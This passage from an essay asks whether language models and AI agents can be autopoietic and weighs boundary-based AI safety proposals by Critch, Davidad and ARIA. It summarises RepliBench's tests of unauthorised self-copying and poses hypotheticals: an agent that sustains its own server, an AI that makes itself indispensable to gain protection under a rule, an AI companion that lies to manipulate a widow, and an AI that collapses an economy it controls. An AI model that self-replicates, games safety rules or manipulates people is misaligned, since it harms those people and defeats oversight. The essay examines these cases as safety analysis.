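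The simulated cell therefore produces a boundary on the grid but not in the computer. Once someone has fixed which memory location stands for which square, the boundary on the grid doesn't depend on who is observing it. Changing the value of a square in the wall opens a gap, which a spare link may later close.

### What makes the parts of a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It does this with billions of stored numbers, its *weights*, which its developers set by training it on a huge amount of text. To apply the definition of autopoiesis, one has to ask what makes each of its parts:

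| Part | What makes or maintains it | Does the model's own activity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training run that the developer sets up | Not while the model is answering |
| Running process | The operating system and other software | No |
| Text so far | The user and the model | Yes |
| Processors and memory | Chip factories and technicians | No |
| Electricity | Power stations | No |

The model's weights fit Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint, since they channel each prediction and remain unchanged by it. They are also precarious while the model runs, because the charge in each memory cell can leak away within a fraction of a second unless the hardware rewrites it. But the hardware does this for any data, including a photograph, and nothing the model outputs helps maintain its weights.

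Only the text forms a loop, because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. This resembles the loop of activity in a nervous system, where the cells also don't make one another. Unlike that activity, the text remains in storage when the model stops.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reached a similar conclusion in *Transforming Agency* (2024), using the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped set out in 2009. They argued that a language model fails the condition of individuality because it isn't the product of its own activity, fails the condition about norms because it doesn't generate its own goals, and partly fails the condition of asymmetry because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions.

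An AI *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a way to run programs, so its output changes things and the results come back as new input. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that such agents, and models that retain information between sessions, have a kind of circularity. They regard this as only an approximation of closure, because the loops pass information around without regenerating the constraints that make the loops possible.

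That seems right about agents as people normally run them, but an agent could in principle maintain some of its constraints. Suppose an agent earns money by fixing other people's software and spends it on renting a server. The server keeps the agent running, the agent's work pays the rent, and if either stopped, the other would soon stop too. These processes pass Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure, and they are precarious. If the agent also compares its weights with a backup and replaces any damaged ones, it maintains a constraint as well.

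But the agent doesn't make the server. A bacterium copies its DNA somewhat as the agent copies its weights, but its genes also specify the enzymes that read and copy them. The agent's weights don't specify the processors that read them. Like the enzymes that chemists put into reverse micelles, a processor is a lasting part of the system, not food. This agent would therefore be organizationally closed without being autopoietic.

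Rubin and colleagues also object that people chose AI systems' objectives and training procedures. This argument is weaker because it concerns where a system came from, not what keeps it going. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a genome they had synthesized from a computer file into a bacterium, and the resulting cells grew and divided. The cells made their own parts even though people had chosen the genome.

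### Who decides what counts as one system?

Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, separate two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers usually mean *behavioural autonomy*, in which a machine acts without its maker's guidance in some relevant respect. *Constitutive autonomy* is a system's capacity to make itself a distinct unit under precarious conditions. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), by Froese and Tom Ziemke, makes this capacity a design principle for artificial intelligence, requiring a system to generate its own identity at some level of description.

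Improving a system's behaviour does not make it constitutively autonomous. In evolutionary robotics, a program tries out many robot controllers, keeps those that perform best and varies them to make the next generation, but the experimenter has to specify in advance what counts as one robot. Froese and Di Paolo proposed leaving this unspecified and using selection to find conditions in which a unit might form by itself, although their model did not meet all the criteria for constitutive autonomy.

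Language models raise the same difficulty. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another. Someone counting AI systems could count sets of weights, running processes or conversations, and the way the software runs gives no reason to choose one over the others.

### Why copying is not self-production

A program can copy itself without producing itself. When an agent copies its weights to another computer, the operating system reads a file and writes the same sequence of numbers there, just as it would copy a photograph. In Maturana and Varela's terms, this is *copying*. A server that starts a hundred identical processes from one stored file comes closer to *replication*, as when a cell makes many identical proteins.

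Copying an AI model's weights is not *self-reproduction*, which works through the same process that produces the original unit, as when *E. coli* divides. Training produced the weights, and copying the file involves no training.

Copying can still lead to evolution. A change in one copy has no effect on later ones if they all come from one stored original, but changes can accumulate if each copy serves as the model for the next. Maturana and Varela describe cultural learning as a case of this second kind. AI agents that altered their own files before copying them could therefore evolve without any of them being autopoietic.

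Safety researchers test whether AI models could copy themselves without permission. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divides this into tasks such as obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, and installing copies that keep running. Models could do many of these tasks in simplified settings, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting installations. Newer models have generally done better on such tests, mostly under controlled conditions.

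Even a perfect score would not be evidence of autopoiesis, because the copies would run on computers that somebody else had made. It could still be evidence of danger. In 1988, a program called the Morris worm caused serious disruption just by copying itself across thousands of computers.

### Can a program have closure?

Rosen claimed that no Turing machine could simulate an (M,R) system. This seems to rule out autopoietic software, since a Turing machine can calculate anything that an ordinary program can. *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) quotes Rosen's definition, under which a function is simulable if some Turing machine, given any valid input, stops after a finite number of steps with the right answer.

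Rubin and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by calling life "non-computable":

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms captures everything that is true of the system.
- Describing the system as a processor of symbols leaves its autonomy or its grasp of meaning unexplained, even if the predictions are correct.

They attribute the claims about algorithms and axioms to Rosen, and the claim about explanation to Maturana, Varela and later enactive writers. Someone could accept the claim about explanation and still expect a perfect simulation of a bacterium.

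To defend Rosen, Rubin and colleagues use the *halting problem*. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. In 2009, Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart proposed a computable version of Rosen's closure. Rubin and colleagues object that this version relies on a notion of computability that doesn't require a computation to stop. They argue that if every computation must stop, confirming that a network closes amounts to checking whether a program halts, which no general algorithm can do.

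But Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every program, and particular cases can be easy. A computer can test a finite list of processes, such as the glider's, for closure by following the arrows between them.

Requiring a model of life to halt is also odd. A program that follows a glider across an empty grid never halts, yet it can compute where the glider will be after any number of steps. Rubin and colleagues describe closure as a process that doesn't halt, and they accept that their defence of Rosen works only if "computable" means halting. They call their conclusions provisional.

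Their physical example is protein folding. A cell can't maintain its organization without folded enzymes, and they claim that enzymes can't fold their active sites outside an organized cell. But some can. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease in a test tube, and it refolded and worked again. Rubin and colleagues also point out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, depends on shapes that laboratories have already determined. That doesn't show that every algorithm would need them. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated the folding of twelve small proteins by calculating the forces between their atoms.

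López-Díaz and colleagues agree that a single Turing machine can't represent closure, but claim that a group of communicating automata can. They call this *hypercomputation*, meaning computation that no Turing machine can do. In their model, an automaton's memory counts how many times a catalyst has worked, and the catalyst "dies" when the count reaches a set number. But one ordinary computer can run any finite group of such automata by giving each a turn, unless one of them receives an input that no computer could have calculated. If the model does represent closure, this suggests that an ordinary computer can too.

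Even if Rosen was right, it might still be possible to build a self-producing machine. Bacteria arose from chemical processes without anyone simulating those processes first. Rubin and colleagues accept this and regard "wetware", systems made of reacting chemicals, as a promising way to explore early forms of closure. Rosen's claim would also allow a self-producing machine with computers among its parts. A robot factory has motors, furnaces and raw materials as well as programs, and any closure it had would involve all of them.

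The opposite inference fails too. A flight simulator can reproduce the behaviour of an airliner very accurately and never leave the ground.

### A program that is said to produce itself

*The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) presents a candidate for the first provably autopoietic building block for software. Connor is affiliated with Autopoetic, the company that supported the work, and the method is patent-pending.

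A Minary system contains several "perspectives", each with a fixed competency between 0 and 1 on each of a list of topics. In every round, the system picks a few topics and receives a random signal for each. A perspective's response to a topic is the signal minus its competency, plus an adjustment left over from earlier rounds. The system averages each perspective's responses, and calculates the difference *d* between the group's average and the perspective's own. It then updates the perspective's adjustment, Δ, for each of the chosen topics:

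new Δ = α*d* + (1 − α)Δ,

where α is a small number such as 0.02. In one of Connor and Defant's examples, the signals are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, and all the adjustments start at zero:

| Perspective | Competencies | Average response | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.133 | −0.1 |
| Generalist | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Anti-specialist | 0.05, 0.85, 0.90 | −0.067 | 0.1 |

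If every signal had been 0.2 higher, every response and the group's average would also have been 0.2 higher, and *d* would have stayed the same. Because the signals always cancel out in this way, Connor and Defant infer that the adjustments come entirely from inside the system. They treat these adjustments as the system's identity and conclude that it produces itself while its output still responds to the outside world.

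The same reasoning would apply to a pair of thermometers. Suppose one always reads a degree higher than the other, and someone keeps a running average of the difference. The room's temperature cancels out, so the average depends only on the thermometers, and it would climb back to one degree if someone reset it to zero. But the average plays no part in producing the thermometers.

Minary's adjustments likewise depend on the perspectives' competencies but never change them. When the system considers one topic at a time, Connor and Defant's formula implies that each adjustment settles at half the difference between the perspective's competency and the group's average. A perspective with a competency of 0.95 in a group that averages 0.5 ends up with an adjustment of 0.225. Connor and Defant mention possible versions in which the perspectives evolve through the feedback, but their proofs cover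 only fixed perspectives.

They also anticipate the objection that updating numbers isn't production. They reply that the components of a computation are its states, and that requiring a program to produce its own code or hardware would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition. They have a point about hardware, since a bacterium doesn't make its own atoms either. But programs can produce code. In the 1990s Walter Fontana and Leo Buss filled a simulated vessel with small programs that took one another as input and gave new programs as output. Although the simulation kept removing programs at random, some collections settled into sets whose members went on producing one another.

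Those sets are much closer to a network of production than Minary is. But the programs mix freely, so the sets have no boundary and are better examples of organizational closure than of autopoiesis.

### Machines that make their own parts

Bianchini concludes that existing AI systems are not autopoietic. Programmers assemble some of them from modules for functions such as memory and perception, and neural networks organize themselves only within a layout their designers fixed. He doesn't rule out autopoietic AI in principle, and he finds chemical AI the most promising approach. Researchers in that field build logic circuits and artificial neurons out of reacting chemicals. He also sees no obstacle in principle to reproducing the same relations on ordinary computers. The result would be like the cell on the grid, however, because its boundary would exist only in the simulation.

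To be autopoietic, a physical machine would have to make its own physical parts. Froese and Di Paolo report an objection from Moreno and colleagues that robots consist of inert components, whereas molecules already act on one another. This helps explain why a self-producing robot is harder to make than a self-producing droplet, but it doesn't show that machines could never make and install their own components.

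Some machines already do a little of this. The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and put the machine together. *Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes rod-shaped robot modules that join up and grow by taking in more modules. The robots take in modules that are already made, just as a growing salt crystal takes in existing ions.

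The nearest thing to a self-producing machine system today is an industrial network that includes people. Chip factories need computers, computers need chips, and both need power stations that computers help to control. Together with the work of the engineers, miners and farmers who keep them going, these processes probably form a closed network. Language models are hardly part of it yet, since chip factories ran without them a few years ago. If the factories came to depend on models to design chips or run equipment, the models would join the network. But the self-maintaining system would then be the whole industry, and nothing in it obviously produces a spatial boundary.

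An engineer could test whether a robot factory was autopoietic by cutting off every delivery except raw materials and energy, removing a part, and seeing whether the factory made and fitted a new one. She would have to repeat this for every kind of lasting part, including the machines that make the other machines and the processors that control them. She would also have to check that the factory's own activity determined its boundary, rather than a fence someone else had built. Leaving the factory alone for two years would be a poor substitute for removing parts, because processors often last ten years or more and might not need replacing in that time.

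## Could proposals for AI to respect boundaries use self-production?

An AI system can damage someone else's boundary even if it has none of its own. Since 2022 a few researchers have proposed that advanced AI systems should treat people's boundaries as limits they must not violate. They mostly define these boundaries as Markov blankets, but any row of masses on springs has those too. Self-production might improve on this definition because it gives a reason to protect a person's skin rather than a surface a metre outside it.

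### Measuring what leaks through

Critch sets out the mathematics in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the world into an environment (*E*) and a living system, and the system into its interior, or *viscera* (*V*), and its boundary. The boundary has a *passive* part (*P*), such as the retina, and an *active* part (*A*), such as the muscles of the hand. These parts roughly correspond to Friston's sensory and active states. Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence should come in through *P* and go out through *A*, and approximate because some influence will probably bypass them.

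He measures the leaks in each direction:

Infil(φ) = Agg Mut((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | (*V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ))

Exfil(φ) = Agg Mut((*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁); *V*ₜ | (*A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ))

Mut is mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing from another when we already know everything after the vertical bar. Agg combines the values at different moments *t* into one figure, for instance by averaging them, and φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. *Infiltration* is how much we learn about the system's next state from the environment, beyond what we already know from the system's present state. *Exfiltration* is the same measure for the interior's effect on the outside.

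Suppose a woman sits in a room with a lamp and a hidden X-ray source, each of which is on or off with equal probability at every moment. The lamp affects her brain only through her eyes, so if we already know the state of her eyes, we learn nothing more about her next state from the lamp. The lamp therefore contributes 0 bits of infiltration. If the X-rays leave a harmless trace in her tissue whenever the source is on, they contribute 1 bit.

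Now suppose that the source leaves no trace but kills her one time in ten when it is on. The infiltration at that moment falls to about 0.05 bits, because her survival reveals little about whether the source was on. If the source is certain to be on and certain to kill her, infiltration is zero, because her death reveals nothing new. The formula measures information rather than damage, and its value depends on which histories φ treats as likely.

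Critch's definition also requires something like self-production. The boundary and viscera must together make decisions that perpetuate the system, including its ability to perpetuate itself. He models these decisions as a rule that gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A* based on the current *V*, *A* and *P*. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. On this account, a system survives as long as its decisions keep the rule roughly true of it.

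Like autopoiesis, this is circular, but it preserves a pattern of decisions and need not produce any parts. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger could meet the condition.

Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, comes closer to Maturana and Varela. He defines membranes as things that "maintain themselves despite environmental perturbation", and prefers the word "membrane" to "boundary" partly because it suggests something living. But he too suggests formalizing membranes with Markov blankets, which don't capture this self-maintenance.

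### From a measure to a prohibition

Critch hopes that boundaries will prove more fundamental than preferences. An AI system could avoid breaking a bacterium's membrane without working out what, if anything, the bacterium prefers. He also speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop shared conventions for respecting boundaries, because very different systems can agree on concepts such as information and causation.

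The software engineer David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, wanted to turn this into a safety specification. His proposal was to confine a very capable AI and release only those of its plans that passed a formal check. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the proposal relied on a "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", the conjecture that there is a list of prohibitions that people can understand and an AI can obey, and that obeying them would make humanity's survival very likely. His leading candidate for the list was a ban on violating people's boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, he says he mainly means human boundaries and wants to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

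Davidad also proposed a test for violations that differs from Critch's infiltration. In a reply to Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), he says an action *pierces* a boundary if it worsens the predictions of a model that assumes the boundary, relative to those of a model that allows influences to cross it. This test counts the X-ray source that is always on as a violation, provided the model describes how people normally live and not how they fare next to that source.

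Davidad went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, and is now the programme's technical adviser. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency would put more into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Davidad's successor, Ammann, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Somebody still has to say which outcomes are harmful, and Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over the risks they accept.

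The programme's current applications are mostly in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Containing an agent also requires a boundary, but engineers design it and place it around the AI. Lakin's work on boundaries around people seems to have slowed, since the newest post he lists in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety* is about two years old.

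### What the proposals need

A rule against violating boundaries needs four things:

- **Location:** a way to find the boundary that the AI can't redefine to suit its plans.
- **Coverage:** boundaries around everything the rule is supposed to protect.
- **Degree:** a measure of partial violation, since nobody can avoid affecting other people altogether.
- **Permission:** a way to tell harm from crossings that are harmless or welcome.

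### Can the AI move the line?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski raised a problem, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, with using Markov blankets to pick out things that move. In a model of the world where each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. A grasshopper that jumps left or right depending on what it sees occupies different regions in different histories, so no fixed set contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else in every history.

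Demski later accepted that the argument assumes too much. A modeller can use variables such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface", wherever that surface is. Critch's boundary can be any function of the state of the world, so it might follow a grasshopper in this way. But someone has to supply a function that picks out the same grasshopper before and after the jump. Demski also told Lakin, in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, that he would like a mathematical definition of *trying* not to violate another agent's boundary, which none of the formulas above provides.

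Self-production helps because it explains what makes the surface the same one over time. The grasshopper's body keeps making and repairing its outer layer as it moves, so one can find the surface by following that production. Nave pointed out against Friston that an organism's boundary persists by constant replacement. A rule for AI to respect boundaries has to follow a boundary of this kind.

Self-production also gives people a way to check where an AI draws a boundary. If the AI's model places a man's boundary at the wall of his house, a doctor can object, without access to the AI's variables, that the man's body heals a cut in his skin but doesn't repair a crack in the plaster. Tests for closure still depend on which processes someone chooses to study, so people would have to fix that choice in advance and not leave it to the AI. Davidad intended a similar safeguard, with humans helping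 to build the world-model.

An AI could still change the facts that the test relies on. Suppose a man would die without the AI system that controls his insulin pump, and the system would stop running without his payments. He and the AI's control of the pump then form one closed network, like an animal that depends on a pacemaker powered by its own heartbeat. A rule that protected closed networks would protect the AI as part of the man, and any system could gain this protection by making itself indispensable to someone. To prevent this, the rule should count only what the body makes and repairs, which excludes the pump.

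### Too much and too little

Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border. Only the membrane and the skin are clearly self-produced. A fence doesn't mend itself, a firewall doesn't make the computer it runs on, and a nation's borders depend on people recognizing them. A rule based on self-production would leave the protection of property and institutions to the law.

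A rule that protected everything that produces its own boundary would also protect the bacteria in an infected wound and the cells of a tumour. Davidad avoids this by limiting his rule to *moral patients*, beings whose welfare or autonomy matters for their own sake, but autopoiesis doesn't determine which beings are moral patients.

For the people it does cover, a rule based on self-production would forbid some harms that a rule based on blankets would not. A commenter asked Davidad whether destroying all of someone's food without touching their body would pierce their boundary. He answered "almost surely not", and said that his plan would need separate goals such as providing clean water and food. But a starving body eventually stops making its own parts, so a rule against causing the loss of closure would forbid destroying the food, even though nothing crosses the skin.

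Davidad expected that his plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which happens inside a person's Markov blanket. Under a closure rule, giving someone cancer is a violation because a tumour can destroy the network that maintains the body. Failing to cure cancer is a violation only if the rule also requires the AI to help.

Some harms break neither kind of rule. Another commenter describes someone who deliberately hurts a man called Steve by secretly hurting people Steve cares about. Steve never finds out, so nothing crosses his boundary and his body functions as before.

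### How much harm?

Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so by itself it would treat a broken leg and a paper cut alike, as events a person survives. The limit of viability that Di Paolo introduced along with adaptivity offers a scale. Running the equation for the invented cell forward, with 1 as the normal amount of membrane, shows how long the cell takes to get back above 0.9 after an injury:

| Membrane destroyed | Amount left | Time to recover |
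|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0.7 | 4 hours |
| 60 per cent | 0.4 | 10 hours |
| 80 per cent | 0.2 | Never, without help |

Doubling the injury more than doubles the recovery time, and a somewhat larger injury is fatal. A rule could limit how close an AI may bring anyone to a fatal injury, or how long the recovery may take. Injuries could rank differently on these two measures, so someone would have to choose which one to limit.

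A person can also lose adaptivity while their body stays intact. Someone who has lost all feeling in a hand, for example, may leave it on a hot stove. A measure of harm could therefore include damage to a person's ability to notice danger and move away from it, as well as how close the person currently is to danger.

Both measures concern survival, but people care about much more than that. A careful enough torturer could cause severe pain without injuring the body or shortening life, and so score close to zero on both.

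### Viruses, food and surgeons

A commenter on Lakin's post asked why a virus entering a cell should count as a violation when a nutrient entering doesn't. The cell's own machinery lets both in, and the commenter couldn't see how to distinguish them without appealing to preferences.

Self-production provides a way to distinguish useful boundary crossings from harmful ones by their effects rather than by how they enter. A nutrient that enters a cell helps to maintain it, while a virus doesn't. This distinction is probably the most useful part of the idea for proposals that AI should respect boundaries.

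Surgery seems at first to be another success for self-production. A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the skin, and infiltration is high because the knife changes the body in ways the senses don't mediate. Davidad uses this case to show that a simple boundary-protecting AI might be overzealous and stop the operation. Judged by self-production, the operation is acceptable because the body keeps making blood and skin throughout, the wound closes, and the patient is further from death than before.

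Suppose, however, that the surgeon drugs a healthy man and takes one of his kidneys. The skin heals, and the remaining kidney grows to do most of the work that both once did. The man may well live as long as he would have otherwise, so the theft barely threatens his self-production. By that measure, an operation to save someone who has refused it would even count in the surgeon's favour. Yet both people have been seriously wronged, because neither agreed to the operation.

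To account for agreement, Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open up, the crossing isn't a violation. This gives the right answer for the kidney, because the drug bypassed the man's decision rule. Davidad hoped for something more general, which he calls "boundary protocols", but said in 2024 that he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Lakin accepts that consent removes the conflict in ordinary surgery, but adds that it doesn't always excuse a violation.

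The law already has fairly detailed rules on consent to surgery. In most countries the patient must be able to understand the decision, know the main risks and be free from pressure. Doctors can usually treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent. None of these rules follows from how a body maintains itself.

### Manipulation through speech

Imagine an AI companion that talks to a lonely widow every evening for a year. It falsely tells her that her children plan to put her in a home, and persuades her to stop seeing them and sign over her house. Nobody has touched her, and she eats and sleeps well.

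Her self-production continues without interruption. Infiltration is also zero, because every word came in through her ears, as the boundary is supposed to work. Davidad acknowledged that manipulation is "a weak point" of the whole concept. He said that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but that advertising might if it is unlike anything people normally encounter.

One could appeal to the enactive idea that habits and relationships can sustain themselves as bodies do. On this view, the widow's bond with her children sustained itself because each visit led to the next, so the AI did destroy something self-sustaining when its lies broke that cycle.

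But good advice can also disrupt such patterns, as when a doctor persuades a smoker to quit a self-sustaining habit. The widow's new suspicion may also sustain itself, like the beliefs in panic disorder. A rule that protected every self-sustaining pattern would then protect the suspicion and forbid a friend from talking her out of it. The AI differs from the doctor in how it influenced the widow, by lying to her and exploiting her loneliness, rather than in what it disrupted.

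Davidad suggested two remedies. One is to forbid very capable AI systems from communicating with people, and to have weaker AIs reject any plan that contains a meaningful message to a human. The other is to use a formal criterion for deception, which requires a model of what people believe. A ban on communication would work better as a temporary precaution than as a permanent rule, since people want AI systems to answer their questions. A criterion for deception would miss manipulation by true statements, such as reminding the widow every evening of each birthday her children forgot.

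### A combined criterion

Self-production can supply part of a workable rule, mainly the part about bodies:

| Question about a plan | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Whom does the rule protect? | Moral argument and law |
| Where is each person's body, and what keeps it going? | Self-production |
| How much closer to death would the plan bring them? | Limits of viability |
| Would it change them other than through their senses? | Critch's infiltration, or Davidad's piercing |
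| Did they agree? | The law and ethics of consent |
| Would it deceive or exploit them? | A separate standard for speech |

The physical part could take the form that Ammann describes. For each protected person, the rule would require that

P(loss of closure | plan) − P(loss of closure | baseline) ≤ ε,

where the baseline is what would happen without the plan and ε is the largest extra risk the rule allows. Self-production defines the event whose probability matters, which is an improvement on leaving "harm" undefined. It doesn't determine ε. If the limit is one in a million per person and a plan affects all 8 billion people on Earth, the rule permits up to 8,000 expected deaths.

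The baseline matters just as much. A comment on Lakin's compilation describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops, so that everyone starves. If the baseline is that the AI does nothing from now on, stopping matches it and counts as adding no risk. The rule would have to compare the outcome with a world in which the AI had never taken over the economy, or treat stopping as an action.

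Consent must be able to override the physical part of the rule. A woman who donates a kidney to her brother accepts a roughly one in 10,000 risk of death, a hundred times the limit in the example, for no medical benefit, and most people think she should be free to do so. But if consent can lift the limit, an AI that is very good at persuasion could get almost anyone to consent. The standard for speech therefore has to apply first, and the theory of autopoiesis contributes nothing to that standard.
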